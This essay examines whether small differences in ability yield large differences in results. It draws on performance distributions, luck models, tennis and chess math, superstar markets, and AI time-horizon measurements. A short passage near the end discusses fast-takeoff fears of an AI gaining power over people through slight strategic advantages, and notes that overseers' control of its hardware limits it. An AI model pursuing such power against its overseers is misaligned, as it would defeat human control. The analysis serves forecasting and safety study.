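| Weeks on the *New York Times* fiction bestseller list, among authors with at least six | 46% |
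| World income, 2005 | 21% |
| Citations to scientists with long careers | 7.2% |
| Papers by scientists with long careers | 4.0% |
| Output in jobs of medium complexity, such as cook | 3.7% |
| Output in jobs of low complexity, such as mail carrier | 3.0% |

Several of these figures come from fitted curves, and the groups differ in how selective they are, so small gaps between rows mean little, but large gaps are more informative. Daniel and Todd count both founders and physicists as heavy-tailed, but their top shares differ by a factor of more than ten. They also count scientific papers as heavy-tailed and the output of cooks as light-tailed, yet the top shares for those two are nearly the same.

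Shockley's model accounts for some rows more easily than others. In the example with eight factors worth 10% per SD, the top 1% produce about 2% of the total if the factors are independent and 6% if they move together. The 6% figure is close to the share for citations. A log-normal distribution in which the top 1% hold 80% needs an SD of about 3.2 in the logarithm. To produce this with eight factors, one SD on each would have to be worth about 49% if they all moved together, or a threefold advantage if they were independent. Small personal differences are therefore unlikely to explain start-up fortunes unless something else enlarges them.

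Organisational psychologists have argued for years about whether performance at work follows a bell curve. Many assumed it did, and some employers told supervisors to make their ratings fit one. O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) challenged this assumption in *The Best and the Rest*, using 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. They left out people whose performance only a supervisor had rated. In their first study, they counted articles by 490,185 researchers in the leading journals of 54 fields, and a Pareto distribution fitted better than a bell curve in every field.

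The bell curve was easy to rule out for these data. The sample included only researchers who had published at least one article in those journals, and they averaged fewer than two articles each. A symmetrical curve can't describe counts that cluster at the minimum of one and extend far above it. The result is strong evidence against the bell curve for this measure but weak evidence for the Pareto distribution, since O'Boyle and Aguinis did not compare the Pareto with a log-normal.

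Beck, Beatty and Sackett replied in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* (2014) that large departures from the bell curve often come from how researchers measure performance. Daniel and Todd take light-tailed examples from the paper, including call-centre staff's average call length and basketball players' points per minute on court. Career point totals could be distributed very differently, because coaches give more minutes to players who score slightly more per minute. In that case, the scoring rate is a better guide to skill than the total, which is an outcome that also depends on playing time.

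Daniel and Todd doubted the statistics on both sides. Beck and colleagues tested the bell curve only against an exponential distribution, which is not heavy-tailed. They did so partly because their software often failed when they tried a Pareto distribution. Aguinis and colleagues returned to the subject in 2016 with 229 datasets to test whether features of a job, such as its complexity, go with a heavier tail. They judged how heavy a tail was by how closely the dataset matched its best-fitting power law. Daniel and Todd rightly questioned this method, because data can match a power law poorly and still have a heavy tail. They concluded that performance can follow either a bell curve or a heavy-tailed one, depending on the job and the measure.

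Researchers can seldom identify the exact curve, even from good data. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2009) re-examined 24 data sets that earlier researchers had described as power laws, and in all but one they either ruled out a power law or found another curve that fitted about as well. The choice of curve matters most for the rarest cases. Daniel and Todd describe two software packages that fitted slightly different power laws to the same bestseller data. One power law implied that the top 1% of authors held 71% of the weeks on the list, and the other implied 46%.

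### Equal talent, unequal results

Luck can also multiply. Zener worked out what would happen to a class of entrepreneurs who all had the same chances. Each year an entrepreneur's capital is equally likely to rise or fall by a given factor, and the entrepreneur spends a fixed fraction of it on living expenses and taxes. Wealth then settles into a Pareto distribution with

α = 2*a*/*s*²

where *a* is the fraction spent and *s* is the typical yearly change in the logarithm of capital. Zener took α to be 5/3, the observed value for high incomes, and assumed that people spent 10% a year. This requires *s* to be about 0.35, which means an even chance of gaining 42% or losing about 30%. With that α, the richest 1% hold about 16% of the wealth. After forty such years, an entrepreneur whose luck was three SDs above the median would be more than 700 times as rich as the median one, without being any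 better at business.

Zener had not measured *a* or *s* and could show only that the required values were plausible. The calculation therefore proves that a Pareto distribution can arise among people of equal ability, but it doesn't estimate how much real wealth comes from luck. It also fits capital better than scientific papers, because a lucky investor has more money to invest the following year, while a scientist with a lucky result still has the same number of working hours.

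Success in science can also build on itself through reputation, grants and better students. The sociologist Robert Merton called this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. In a simple model, two equally talented scientists start with one paper each, and each new paper goes to one of them with a probability proportional to the number they already have. Once they have 100 papers between them, every split from 1–99 to 99–1 is equally likely. About a fifth of the time, one of the two scientists will have at least 90.

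The economist Herbert Simon developed a general model of this kind in 1955. According to *Comparison of the Research Effectiveness of Chemistry Nobelists and Fields Medalist Mathematicians* (2014), Simon's model fitted the numbers of papers by chemists, economists, mathematicians and physicists well. But Zener found that it fitted the chemists poorly when he plotted how many authors had at least a given number of papers, which makes the upper end of the distribution easier to see.

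Sornette, Wheatley and Cauwels (2019), in *The fair reward problem*, object to luck models that assume merit follows a bell curve, including one by Pluchino and colleagues (2018). If merit on complex tasks comes from many factors multiplied together, it should have a heavier tail than a bell curve, and models that ignore this will overstate the role of luck. They also note that an early lead is not always decisive. Google entered the search market late, in 1997, and became the most popular search engine within three years. They conclude that neither pure luck nor pure merit can explain success.

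The objection is fair but partly circular, because Sornette and colleagues base their log-normal distribution of merit largely on Shockley's publication counts. Those counts are outcomes, so they already include any luck and accumulated advantage the scientists had. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to follow the same people over time or measure their ability before the results come in.

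### From outcomes back to ability

Sinatra and colleagues (2016) followed 2,887 physicists with long careers. They assumed that a paper's citation count equals *Q* × *p*, where *Q* is constant for each scientist and *p* is luck, drawn afresh for every paper from the same distribution for everyone. They rejected a version in which all scientists had the same *Q*. Luck explained most of the variation between single papers, but much of that luck averaged out over a career.

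The spread of *Q* is modest. A physicist in the top 0.1% for *Q* has about four times the median, while one in the top 0.1% for total citations has 14 times the median. Total citations vary more because they also depend on luck and on the number of papers a scientist writes. *Q* and the number of papers have only a very weak positive correlation, which counts against the idea that the factors behind scientific success all increase together, at least for these two.

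Sinatra and colleagues also found that a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of their papers. This is evidence against a simple Matthew effect within careers, because the biggest successes should come late if reputation steadily attracted more citations. But *Q* includes anything that stays with a scientist, such as a place in a famous department or a popular field, so it is an upper estimate of personal ability only if these advantages go to people who are already able. The sample also leaves out everyone who abandoned research early.

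A lottery is the clearest example of why heavy tails are poor evidence about the effect of ability. People who buy more tickets win more on average, and winnings are extremely unequal, but doubling the number of tickets only doubles the expected winnings. Daniel and Todd make the same point with a model in which performance equals intelligence multiplied by luck. If luck is independent of intelligence, a person with 20% more intelligence should expect 20% more output, even if the luckiest people produce hundreds of times as much as the rest. The third step of the Pareto-style argument depends on how much expected output rises with cognition, which can't be determined from the length of the tail.

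Agarwal and Gaulé (2018) used scores from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils scored out of 42. Each extra point was associated with 2.6% more mathematical papers and 4.5% more citations later in life. Compounded over 20 points, this amounts to about 1.7 times as many papers and 2.4 times as many citations. The associations were almost as large among contestants from the same year who took doctorates at the same university, so better universities explain little of them. Early training may still explain part of the associations, since an Olympiad score measures skill at about age 18.

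The gap was much wider for the highest prize, the Fields Medal. An Olympiad gold medallist was about a hundred times as likely to win one as someone with a doctorate from one of the ten best mathematics programmes. Only two to four mathematicians receive the medal every four years, so a modest lead in mathematics can decide who gets it.

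## How contests widen small edges in chess and sport

Prizes such as the Fields Medal depend on how mathematicians compare with one another. Contests like these can enlarge a small advantage in two steps. Repeated competition makes the slightly better competitor more likely to finish ahead, and rewarding people by rank then turns a narrow lead into a large difference in reward. Sport is a good place to study the two steps separately, because organisers record points, moves and seconds as well as results and prize money.

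### From a tennis point to a match

A tennis player wins a game by taking at least four points with a lead of at least two. Let *p* be the player's chance of winning each point and *q* = 1 − *p* the opponent's. Peña, Das and Wu (2026), in *Game, Set, Match*, assume that points are independent of one another and obtain this chance of winning the game:

*G* = *p*⁴ + 4*p*⁴*q* + 10*p*⁴*q*² + 20*p*³*q*³ × *p*²/(*p*² + *q*²)

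The first three terms cover games in which the opponent wins zero, one or two points. The last covers games that reach deuce, which is three points each. From deuce, either player can win by taking the next two points, and if they take one each, the score returns to deuce. The player's chance of winning from deuce is therefore *p*² / (*p*² + *q*²).

If *p* is 0.51, the first three terms add up to 0.363. The players reach deuce in 31.2% of games and the stronger one wins 52.0% of those, which adds 0.162 and brings the total to 0.525. If *p* is 0.55, the two parts are 0.442 and 0.182, for a total of about 0.62. An edge of one percentage point over an even chance thus grows to 2.5 percentage points over a game, and an edge of five grows to about 12.

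A player wins a set by taking six games with a lead of two, or by 7–5, and a tie-break decides the set at 6–6. Imagine that the players always complete ten games. Anyone who wins six or more of them has won the set. At 5–5, a player can still win by taking the next two games, or by taking one of them and then the tie-break. If *g* is the chance of winning a game and *t* the chance of winning the tie-break, the chance of winning the set is:

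*S* = P(6 or more of 10) + P(5 of 10) × [*g*² + 2*g*(1 − *g*)*t*]

For a player who wins 55% of points, *t* is 0.654 and *S* is 0.690 + 0.180 × 0.696, or 0.815. The chance of winning a best-of-three match is then *S*²(3 − 2*S*), or 0.91. For a best-of-five match it is *S*³(10 − 15*S* + 6*S*²), or 0.95. The same steps give the other rows of this table:

| Points won | Games | Sets | Best-of-three matches | Best-of-five matches |
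|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52.5% | 57.1% | 60.6% | 63.2% |
| 54% | 59.9% | 76.3% | 85.9% | 91.0% |
| 55% | 62.3% | 81.5% | 91.0% | 95.3% |
| 57% | 67.0% | 89.5% | 96.9% | 99.0% |
| 60% | 73.6% | 96.3% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

These figures assume that a player has the same chance of winning every point. Good players win far more points when they serve, but accounting for this has little effect on who wins. In one of Peña and colleagues' examples, a player wins 60% of points on serve against an opponent who wins 55% on serve. If both serve equally often, the first player wins 52.5% of all points. That player wins the set 66.9% of the time, compared with 67.3% if the chance is 52.5% on every point.

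A very small edge makes the stronger player a reliable winner only over many repetitions. Someone who wins 51% of points still loses nearly four best-of-five matches in ten. Over *n* points, the stronger player's expected lead grows in proportion to *n*, while the standard deviation of the lead grows only as the square root of *n*. At 51%, the expected lead after 100 points is two points, with a standard deviation of ten. The expected lead reaches two standard deviations after about 10,000 points, when the stronger player has roughly a 98% chance of being ahead. A player who wins 55% of points has an edge five times as large and reaches the same chance after about 400 points, one twenty-fifth as many.

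The tennis player Roger Federer (2024) told graduating students in *Roger Federer Holds Court at Dartmouth Commencement* that he had won almost 80% of his 1,526 singles matches but only 54% of the points in them. The calculation predicts too many wins for a player who wins 54% of points, giving 86% for best-of-three matches and 91% for best-of-five. One likely reason is that his opponents varied in strength. If a player wins 51% of points against half of his opponents and 57% against the rest, he wins about 54% of points overall but only 79% of best-of-three matches, because the extra points against weak opponents come in matches he would nearly always have won anyway.

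Points also affect one another, and Peña and colleagues call their assumption of independence an idealisation. In darts, the contest itself can change how well people perform. The players throw in turn and can't interfere with each other's darts, and a partly random draw decides who meets whom. Brox and Goller (2024), in *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance*, studied 4,776 professional contests and found that underdogs threw worse the more one-sided the match was. Favourites threw somewhat better, especially in the first half, so they won more often than the difference in ability alone would suggest.

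Brox and Goller had expected favourites to relax against weak opponents. They suggest strong players may instead choke in close contests, or dread losing to someone much weaker. Either explanation would make the usual gap between two players' scores a poor guide to how one-sided their match will be. Favourites did throw worse when a strong opponent was waiting in the next round, so mismatches don't always help them as much.

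### Small errors on the chessboard

A chess move can be slightly worse than the best one or can lose the game at once, so counting good and bad moves is not enough to measure how well someone plays. Chess programs estimate the size of each mistake in pawns, the least valuable pieces. If the best move would leave a player half a pawn ahead and the chosen move leaves the position equal, the error is half a pawn.

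Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, used the program Rybka 3 to measure errors in tournament games between players with nearly equal ratings. They left out the first eight moves of each game, where players often repeat known openings, and positions in which one side was more than three pawns ahead. They also gave less weight to errors made when either side had a large advantage, because people seem to judge the difference between moves relative to the overall state of the game.

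In games from 2006 to 2009, players rated about 2700, among the world's best, lost an average of 0.056 pawns per move on this adjusted scale. Players rated about 1600 lost 0.137, or 2.4 times as much. The stronger group chose the program's top-ranked move 56% of the time and the weaker group 43%. Much of the difference therefore comes from the size of the mistakes. When players chose another move, the stronger group lost an average of about 0.13 pawns and the weaker group about 0.24.

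The two groups faced different positions, and some positions invite more mistakes than others. Regan, Macieja and Haworth, in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, dealt with this by estimating how players at each level would perform on a common set of positions. For ratings from 2200 to 2700, they fitted a straight line:

rating = 3571 − 15,413 × average error per move

A gap of 200 rating points therefore corresponds to 200/15,413, or about 0.013 pawns per move. In *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, Regan (2012) estimates that each player makes about 30 important decisions per game. Over a game, the weaker player should then lose about 0.39 pawns more than the stronger one, which is enough for the stronger player to score about 76% of the points.

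On the common positions, a player rated 2200 should lose 0.088 pawns per move and one rated 2700 should lose 0.057. The weaker player's average error is only about 54% larger, but the stronger player should score about 95% of the points when they meet. Even between players rated 1600 and 2700, the ratio of average errors falls within the range of two to three that Wechsler found for many human abilities.

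Adding up errors simplifies what happens in a game, because players don't usually lose a hundredth of a pawn on every move. The extra 0.39 pawns could come from one additional full-pawn mistake, measured on the adjusted scale, every two or three games. Consecutive decisions are also related, because a player may spend several moves on a bad plan. The University at Buffalo computer science lecture notes *CSE702 Spring 2025 Week 4* (2025) give the example of Viswanathan Anand, who missed a chance against Magnus Carlsen because he was fixed on advancing a pawn.

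The measurements also depend on the chess program, Rybka. Regan and Haworth estimated its rating at about 2650 to 2700 at the settings they used, so it could not reliably judge the very best players. The line implies a rating just below 3600 for perfect play, but "perfect" here means only that Rybka would find no errors. However, the link between accuracy and rating does not depend on the 2011 sample. The Buffalo notes describe a later model, trained on players rated from 1025 to above 2825, in which the settings for a player's accuracy still change almost linearly with rating.

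The accumulated errors affect the result through the value of the position. According to *depth of satisficing* (2015), the average score that players achieve from a position worth *v* pawns to them is almost exactly:

1/(1 + e^(−*av*))

Here *a* depends on the program's scale. This S-shaped (logistic) curve gives an average score of one half in an equal position and is steepest there, so a small lead in accuracy matters most when players are otherwise level. If one player has a much higher rating, the curve shifts sideways, presumably because the weaker player is likely to make more of the mistakes still to come.

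### Seconds and prizes

Sprint times measure performance directly, without a rating system. AI Impacts puts top runners at about twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres, which agrees with other estimates. Sobkowicz, Frank and colleagues (2019), in *Inequalities, chance and success in sport competitions*, put an average man's time at 20 to 22 seconds and the fastest amateurs' times at 13 to 14. Usain Bolt's world record is 9.58 seconds.

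Differences among medal contenders are tiny. Bolt finished 0.12 seconds, or about 1%, ahead of fourth-placed Yohan Blake in the 2016 Olympic final. An Olympic sprinter's time typically varies by about that much between races at the same Games. Some of that variation is deliberate, since men in particular seem to save energy in the early rounds. Even so, the finishing order in a final is much weaker evidence of lasting differences in ability than the gap between any finalist and an average man.

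Sobkowicz and colleagues tried to estimate how much luck matters. They simulated a tournament that began with a million competitors in groups of ten, and only the winner of each group advanced. Each performance was a weighted sum of a fixed talent and a new random amount of luck. The weights that best matched Olympic results since 1968 gave luck 4% of the total for men and 6% for women.

Luck worth 4% has a large effect when competitors are nearly equal. In the men's model, luck can change a performance by up to four percentage points, about four times the gap between first and fourth in 2016. The estimate for women is probably too high, because their model predicts a typical change of 2.4 percentage points between races, compared with 1.3 in the real results. The men's model predicts 1.6, compared with a real change of 1.2.

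When prizes are paid by rank, a narrow win earns as much as a wide one. Sobkowicz and colleagues report that Wimbledon singles champions received £2.25 million in 2018, losing finalists £1.125 million and losing semi-finalists £562,000, so each extra win at this stage doubled the prize. In athletics, the winner of a Diamond League title received $50,000, the runner-up $20,000 and the third-placed athlete $10,000.

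Suppose a man reaches the Wimbledon semi-finals and wins the same share of points against every remaining opponent. If he wins 50% of points, his expected prize is about £1.12 million. If he wins 51%, which is 2% more points, his expected prize rises by over a fifth to £1.37 million, because his chance of winning each best-of-five match rises from 50% to 63%. At 55%, his expected prize is £2.12 million.

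The effect is larger for the title, since a champion must win seven matches in a row. A player who is equal to all his opponents has a 1 in 128 chance of winning it. Someone who wins 51% of points against each of them has a 4% chance, and someone who wins 55% has a 71% chance. These figures are for equally strong opponents, but the later rounds are usually harder.

Even if prize money rose by the same amount each round, the increases near the top would be out of proportion to the small differences in talent there. In one of Sobkowicz and colleagues' simulations without luck, the average talent gap between the winner and the losing finalists was only 1/2,700 of the gap between competitors who lost in the second round and those who lost in the first.

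### Rosen's superstars

Markets can produce large rewards for small advantages even without a tournament. *The Economics of Superstars*, a 1981 paper by the economist Sherwin Rosen, explains that this can happen when customers regard several mediocre performers as a poor substitute for one excellent performer, and when the best performer can serve many customers at little extra cost.

A pianist who plays only in concert halls meets the first condition but not the second, because once the best pianist's hall is full, other listeners have to hear someone else. Recordings remove that limit. If a million people each want a recording of a sonata and the prices are similar, most of them may choose the pianist they consider slightly better. That pianist might earn a hundred times as much as a close rival while giving each listener only a little more pleasure.

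In Rosen's account, income depends on the size of the market as well as talent, which helps to explain why incomes differ between sports. Sobkowicz and colleagues cite estimates that put Bolt's wealth in 2018 at $60 million, five times that of his fellow sprinter Tyson Gay. But Bolt was still far from the hundred richest athletes, who each had more than $100 million. Many of them were presumably less dominant in their own sports, but those sports attracted more money.

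Software costs even less to copy than music. *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets* (Catovic, 2026) cites figures that put the share of US App Store revenue going to the top 1% of publishers that earn money there at about 94%. This concentration fits Rosen's model but does not confirm that quality differs only slightly. Popular apps also gain from advertising, customers' habits and people's preference for apps their friends use. Sobkowicz and colleagues note a similar dispute among researchers over whether expensive stars increase a film's earnings.

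### Beating a rival and solving a problem

A contest result depends on how one competitor compares with another. Suppose two people each attempt 1,000 separate problems, and one has a 55% chance of solving each while the other has a 50% chance. If the only prize goes to the higher score, the better solver has about a 99% chance of winning it. But an employer who needs the problems solved would get about 550 solutions from the better solver and 500 from the other, or 10% more.

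When both players in a contest improve, their improvements can cancel out completely. Peña and colleagues calculate that a tennis player who wins 70% of points on serve wins 90% of service games. If both players serve that well, each still has an even chance of winning the set. They mention the 2010 Wimbledon match between John Isner, known for his powerful serve, and Nicolas Mahut, in which the final set ended 70–68. If two players both raise the share of points they win on serve from 60% to 70%, they both serve much better, but neither will beat the other more often. By contrast, if two medical researchers both get better at finding treatments, patients benefit whichever researcher is ahead.

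This limits how far sport can support the Pareto-style argument, which needs evidence that a small gain in cognition greatly increases what a mind can do. A gold medal shows only that someone did better than the other finalists. If the task were to carry an urgent message 100 metres, Bolt at his 2016 final pace would have arrived 0.12 seconds before Blake, and either of them would have arrived about ten seconds before an average man.

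A good reply to this objection is that conflict and markets are contests too, and people who worry about a fast takeoff often fear that machines will gain power over people or over other machines. A system that was only slightly better at trading or at attacking computer networks might win most of a long series of encounters. Whoever wins a war or a market may also gain resources that make the next victory easier. In such cases, relative success is what matters, so the tennis calculation is more relevant than the number of problems solved.

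Catovic's model shows how a market can work like a contest. Each product attracts customers' attention in proportion to e^(*βq*), where *q* is its quality and *β* is how strongly customers respond to differences in quality. With only two products and no option of using neither, the better one's share is

1/(1 + e^(−*βd*))

where *d* is the difference in quality. This is the same type of curve as the one for chess positions. If *βd* is 0.5, the better product attracts 62% of attention. If it is 3, the share is 95%. A small difference in quality can therefore have a large effect, but only if customers notice it and can easily switch.

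The full model includes an outside option, such as keeping an old product or using none. Better products can attract people who would not otherwise have bought one, so all producers may gain from a general improvement. That cannot happen in a tennis match, where one player's win is the other's loss. Markets are therefore only partly contests, and some of the reward for a better product reflects a real benefit to customers.

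The reply is strongest when one side improves and its rivals do not. Catovic assumes that anyone can enter the market, and finds that when AI makes software cheaper to produce, more producers enter until the expected profit falls to zero. A better tool gives no lasting advantage if competitors can get it too. A small gain in machine cognition can produce repeated victories only if the machine stays ahead of other machines and of the people who use them.

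Real conflicts also lack the even start that makes sport so sensitive to skill. Tennis players begin every game at the same score, on the same court and under the same equipment rules, and winning a game doesn't take away any of the opponent's equipment. Armies and companies start with different amounts of money, equipment and territory, which can outweigh a small difference in thinking. Even in darts, the player who throws first has an advantage, and Brox and Goller found that underdogs performed better when they had it, while the favourites performed no worse. A new AI system might be a slightly better strategist than its opponents and still lose because they control the computers it runs on.

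## Tasks with thresholds and long chains of steps

Some tasks involve no opponent, but a person who falls slightly short still gets nothing from them. A mathematician with all but one step of a proof has not proved the theorem, and a bridge that stops just before the far bank carries no traffic. If many valuable tasks are like this, a slight gain in ability could take a person or a machine from failure to success.

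A commenter on an internet forum argued that most tasks are "all or nothing" or have a very steep learning curve, and gave this as part of the reason for expecting "foom", forum slang for an AI that rapidly improves itself far beyond human ability. The commenter wrote that, as a result, unskilled people are closer to a chimpanzee or a rock than to the best humans in chess, invention, mathematics and theoretical research. The commenter drew the Pareto-style conclusion that small improvements to an AI's cognition should greatly increase its power to affect the world.

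### Minimum and maximum levels

In a simple model of the claim, each task has a minimum level of ability, below which effort achieves nothing, and some tasks also have a maximum, above which more ability adds nothing. In noughts and crosses, the two are close together. Someone who can't foresee the opponent's next move will keep losing, but a child who has learned to avoid every trap plays it as well as a world chess champion. Research mathematics has a high minimum and no known maximum.

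If the minimum level lies inside the range of human ability, some people can do the task and others can't, even if the range is narrow. Everybody does equally well if the maximum is below the range, however wide the range is. Another forum commenter thought that mathematical research has a minimum inside the human range, but that on many other tasks results improve fairly steadily with ability, starting from far below human level. On those tasks, a small gain in cognition brings only a small gain in results.

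### How steep the threshold is

Few thresholds are perfectly sharp, because people sometimes fail at tasks within their ability and sometimes succeed at tasks beyond it. A logistic curve, the same S-shape that links chess positions to scores, allows for this. If *a* is ability, *d* is the difficulty of the task and *k* is the steepness of the curve, the chance of success is

1/(1 + e^(−*k*(*a* − *d*)))

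The chance is one half when ability equals difficulty. Suppose someone improves by one unit, from half a unit below the difficulty to half a unit above it:

| Steepness *k* | Chance before | Chance after | Gain in ability needed to go from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 62% | 4.4 units |
| 4 | 12% | 88% | 1.1 units |
| 10 | 0.7% | 99.3% | 0.44 units |

The same gain in ability can raise the chance of success a little or a lot, depending on how steeply success rises with ability. A jump from failure to success is therefore evidence of a small gain in ability only if we have some other reason to think that the rise is steep.

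Steep curves for single tasks don't make overall progress sudden. If 100 tasks have difficulties spaced one unit apart, someone in the middle of the range who gains one unit of ability can do about one more task, whether *k* is 1 or 10. The same gain would add fifty tasks only if fifty of them had similar difficulties. The forum argument depends on either such a cluster or a single task that makes many others possible, such as doing AI research without human help.

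Tests of AI systems suggest that individual tasks often have sharp thresholds, but that these thresholds are widely scattered. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that on tasks that take human experts between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites a similar finding for METR's data as a whole. In 83% of the sets of repeated attempts, every attempt had the same outcome, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. A slightly better model should succeed at some of the tasks that GPT-5 always fails, but the even split among tasks of similar length is no evidence that it would start to succeed at all of them at once.

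A logistic curve can also describe the total. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a 2026 METR research note by Thomas Kwa, uses one to relate the share of AI research tasks that machines can do to effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms). In this model, raising the share from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. Raising it from 50% to 99% takes about a thousand times as much with the steepest curve Kwa allows, and over 200 million times as much with the shallowest. Kwa calls the inputs educated guesses, and chose a logistic curve partly because it is the simplest one that stays between 0 and 100%.

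### Why long tasks magnify reliability

A long task can have a threshold even if every step in it is easy. If a worker has a chance *p* of getting each step right and one mistake ruins the whole task, the chance of completing *n* steps is *p*ⁿ. The length at which the worker succeeds with probability *s* is therefore

*n* = ln *s* / ln *p*

For an even chance of success, ln *s* is −0.693. At 99% reliability per step, ln *p* is −0.01005, so *n* is 69 steps. At 99.9% reliability, *n* is 693 steps.

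| Reliability per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Two workers who complete each step correctly 99% and 99.9% of the time would be hard to tell apart on a single step. On a task of 69 steps, the first succeeds 50% of the time and the second 93%. On a task of 693 steps, the second still succeeds half the time, while the first succeeds less than once in a thousand attempts. Someone who saw only the longest task would conclude that only one of the workers could do it.

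The effect is strong only when reliability is already high. Improving from 50% to 60% per step lengthens the chain from one step to just 1.4. Doubling the chain from one step to two, then four, eight and sixteen, takes smaller and smaller gains in reliability, from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this pattern to explain why AI progress can look slow on short tests and fast on long ones.

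The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. A worker who is right 99% of the time but catches and fixes nine out of ten mistakes does as well as one who is right 99.9% of the time, so a difference in checking can matter as much as a difference in accuracy. *Scaling laws vs individual differences* suggests that noisier signals between neurons would harm long reasoning much more than quick recognition, and the calculation illustrates this with numbers.

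### Experiments with simple steps

Sinha and colleagues tested language models on a task with trivial steps. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If the total was 20 and the new word was worth −35, the correct answer was −15. Because the models were given both the plan, in the form of the words, and the knowledge, in the dictionary, any failure came from carrying out the steps.

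All but the smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested were almost perfect on the first step. But even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. Larger models lasted for more turns than smaller ones that were also almost perfect on a single step, as the chain calculation predicts.

However, accuracy also fell as the task went on, which the calculation does not allow for. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues altered the record of each model's earlier answers. When they made every earlier answer correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more mistakes they inserted, the further accuracy at turn 100 fell. This effect was no smaller in larger models. Versions of Qwen3 that write out their reasoning before they answer did not have the problem, even when all the earlier answers were wrong.

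In another test, the models received all the words at once. Sinha and colleagues looked for the longest list that each one could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column below works backwards from the length to the reliability per step, assuming that it stays constant:

| Model | Steps | Implied reliability per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude-4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
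| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

GPT-5's implied reliability is less than 0.2 percentage points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but its list is 18 times as long. These figures only roughly estimate reliability on a true chain, because a model can split a long sum into parts and add them separately. Sinha and colleagues also point out that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, which involves many more possible actions and ways to go wrong.

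Zhao found further evidence that reliability depends on task length. In four experiments with two reasoning models, Zhao compared accuracy on the same opening steps in a short task and in one twice as long. Accuracy on those steps was lower in the longer version every time. The largest part of the drop seemed to come from longer lists in the prompt. For these models, then, doubling a task's length lowers reliability more than the chain calculation predicts.

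### Half-lives and time horizons

Most real tasks don't divide into equal steps, so METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to do it. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which a logistic curve fitted to its results predicts a 50% chance of success. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues at METR found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months. The horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter, but doubled at almost the same rate.

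Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the chain idea to these results. He proposed that a model has a constant chance of failing during each minute a task would take a human, so its success rate falls exponentially with task length and its 50% horizon is its half-life. A model with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

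On this account, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. If horizons double every seven months, models will become 99% reliable at tasks of a given length about four years after they first succeed at them half the time.

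A constant failure rate fit the human results less well. The people in METR's tests succeeded about half the time at tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded at 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded at more than 20%. Ord thought that people might be better at recovering from mistakes, or that the figures might combine results from people of different ability.

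In February 2026, Ord concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that his constant failure rate was probably wrong for AI as well. Gus Hamilton had fitted a Weibull curve, which gives the chance of success on a task of length *t* as e^(−(*t*/*λ*)^*k*). The parameter *λ* sets the time scale, and *k* is 1 if the failure rate is constant and below 1 if it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated *k* at about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for humans.

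The choice of curve matters most for high reliability. For a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours, a constant failure rate gives a 99% horizon of about nine minutes, while a Weibull curve with *k* at 0.6 gives about half a minute. METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, and its 99% horizon is about twenty times as long. Ord therefore considers these horizons deeply uncertain.

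A falling curve of this kind doesn't show that models become more reliable as they work. Suppose the failure rate is constant within each task, but half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and half have one of 1,000 minutes. The overall success rate drops from 100% to 62% over the first 20 minutes of task length, but only from 46.7% to 46.0% between 100 and 120 minutes, because almost all the remaining successes are on the easier tasks. Zhao proved that METR's fitted curves are compatible even with a failure rate that rises during every task, so we can't tell from the curves alone how errors build up.

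Horizons have grown quickly since Ord's first paper. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) puts the horizon at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. In January 2026 she had predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative. METR published its newest measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) says in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

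The growth rate of time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. Cotra's 12-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. METR (2026) had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for several such weaknesses and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. However, it also found that a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

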